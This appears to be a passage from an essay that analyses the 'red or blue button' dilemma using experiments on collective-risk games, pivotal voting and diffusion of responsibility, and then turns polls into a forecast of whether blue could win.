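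So when people can't profit from others' generosity, most of them contribute even though they might lose their contribution. This may be partly because each participant expected the others to think the same way. When no one can gain by free-riding, it is natural to predict that others will contribute, which makes contributing seem fairly safe. People who press blue often reason this way about the buttons.

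The comparison weakens in the middle row. A participant whose contribution was decisive gained five dollars, but a voter whose blue press is decisive gains nothing for themselves that pressing red wouldn't have given them. So the participants had a selfish reason to take the risk, and they risked only five dollars.

Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a harsher kind of threshold in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a student could put nothing, two euros or four euros into a common account, and the group had to collect 120 euros by the end. If it did, the students kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they all lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

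Each student's fair share of the target was 20 euros. At a 90 per cent risk, students would each take home 20 euros if their group split the target equally, and an average of four euros if it gave nothing. Even so, only five of the ten groups facing that risk reached the target. Most of the others came close and then lost nearly everything. At a 50 per cent risk, where giving a fair share and giving nothing have the same average payoff, one group in ten reached the target, and at 10 per cent none did.

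Those groups were better placed to cooperate than voters at the buttons. Each had only six members, who could see what the others had given after every round, and a student who held back was still at risk if the group failed, whereas red-pressers are safe whatever happens. If half of such groups still miss a target that would leave every member much better off, a voter shouldn't assume that eight billion strangers will cooperate just because it would be good if they did. The near misses matter too, because the button game kills the most people when blue narrowly loses.

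On the other hand, the students had to agree on how much each would pay, and many may have failed because each waited for somebody else to make up the difference. Voters don't have to bargain like this, because each one either presses blue or doesn't, and nobody gains by leaving it to others.

### When one vote hardly counts

These groups were so small that one person's choice often mattered. Two other experiments tested how people behave as their chance of deciding the outcome falls, and the results seem to conflict.

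In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) had people vote between an option that paid the voters more and one that was better for the group as a whole. They varied the chance that a single vote would decide the outcome. As that chance fell, people who voted became more likely to choose the one that was better for the group.

People have less reason to vote selfishly when their vote is unlikely to be decisive. Suppose the selfish option is worth ten dollars more to a voter, who would also pay one dollar for the satisfaction of having voted decently. If the vote has an even chance of being decisive, voting selfishly is worth five dollars on average, so the voter does that. If the chance is one in a hundred, voting selfishly is worth only ten cents, so the voter votes decently. In a large electorate, a great many people are in this second position.

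Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) found the reverse in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. Their participants could earn ten euros by agreeing to the killing of a healthy mouse, which the researchers would otherwise pay to keep for the rest of its natural life. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice died if at least one member took the money. Participants in groups were more likely to take the money than those who decided alone.

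Suppose each of the other seven members independently has a 50% chance of taking the money. One person's refusal then saves the eight mice only if all seven others also refuse, which has a probability of 1 in 128. A member who gives up ten euros therefore saves a sixteenth of a mouse on average, whereas someone deciding alone can save a whole mouse for the same amount.

The two results are compatible because the selfish choice paid differently in each experiment. In the election, a selfish vote earned money only if it changed the result, so people had little to gain from selfishness when votes rarely mattered. In the experiment with mice, anyone who made the selfish choice was certain to get the ten euros. Participants therefore gained just as much from taking the money when refusals rarely mattered, and they had a better excuse for doing so.

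An online poll about the buttons is like the election, or an even easier case, because respondents give up nothing by choosing blue and get any satisfaction that comes from siding with saving everyone. A real vote would be more like the experiment with mice, because choosing blue can kill the voter even when it doesn't change the outcome. Red guarantees the voter's safety however many people vote. People who choose blue online because one vote hardly matters could therefore choose red in a real vote for the same reason.

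That comparison suggests that the polls overstate support for blue, but the button game also differs from the mouse experiment in ways that might help blue. A single greedy member was enough to kill all the mice, so people in a group of eight had good reason to give up, whereas blue can still win a majority with almost four billion red presses. The expected benefit of refusing the money also fell as groups got larger, but the expected number of people saved by a blue press doesn't change with group size if the forecast stays the same. It is doubtful that ordinary voters would notice this, because one vote in eight billion would probably feel like nothing to most of them.

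Fear for one's life is also not much like wanting ten euros. Many people who would be ashamed to let a mouse die for that amount would feel fully entitled to press red.

### From a poll to a forecast

Polls leave out people such as small children, those who can't follow the question and those who would hit the wrong button. If these people split evenly, they can't change which side wins, however many there are. Suppose a tenth of humanity presses at random and 45 per cent of the rest choose blue. Blue gets 45.5 per cent instead of 45, and still loses. The people who choose deliberately determine the result, but some of them would take those who press at random into account.

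A commenter in the 2023 thread describes how this could happen in one family. The commenter first thought of pressing red, but has a sister who believes her husband is colour-blind, which he denies. She might press blue in case he did so by accident. He knows what she believes, so he might press blue to protect her, and the sister's mother would press blue without hesitation to protect her daughter. The commenter therefore switched to blue. Other families would have different doubts that set off similar chains.

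Such chains can multiply a small number of mistakes, but only up to a point. Let *s* be the share of people who press blue to begin with, and suppose that each blue-presser draws in *k* others on average, where *k* is less than 1. Ignoring people whom two relatives would both draw in, the total is

*s* / (1 − *k*)

If 5 per cent start the chains and each blue-presser draws in an average of *k* = 0.5 people, blue reaches only 10 per cent. At *k* = 0.8, it reaches 25 per cent. For blue to win, *k* would have to be above 0.9. Below that, relatives who press blue out of loyalty add to the deaths. The cooperative majority in the polls can't come mostly from people worried about relatives, such as a colour-blind husband, and a real majority would need many people who press blue for strangers.

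Suppose a voter trusts YouGov's 77 per cent as a measure of what people would like to do, but thinks fear would lower the blue share by anything from 0 to 40 points if the danger were real, with every amount equally likely. The blue share could then be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent, and red would have about one chance in three of winning. Pressing blue would save 1.25 lives on average, so it is the better choice for anyone who values their own life at less than 3.8 strangers' lives.

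If we start from Urban's 58 per cent and make the same allowance, red has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the cutoff drops to 1.6. An impartial person should press blue on either forecast. Someone who values their own life as much as two others should press blue on the first forecast and red on the second.

The allowance for fear matters even more than the choice of poll, but the experiments provide little evidence of how large it should be, because their participants risked only modest sums of money. If a voter is sure that the threat of death would lower blue's share by at least 30 points, then blue would get at most 47 per cent even starting from YouGov's figure, and on that forecast pressing blue has no chance of saving anyone.
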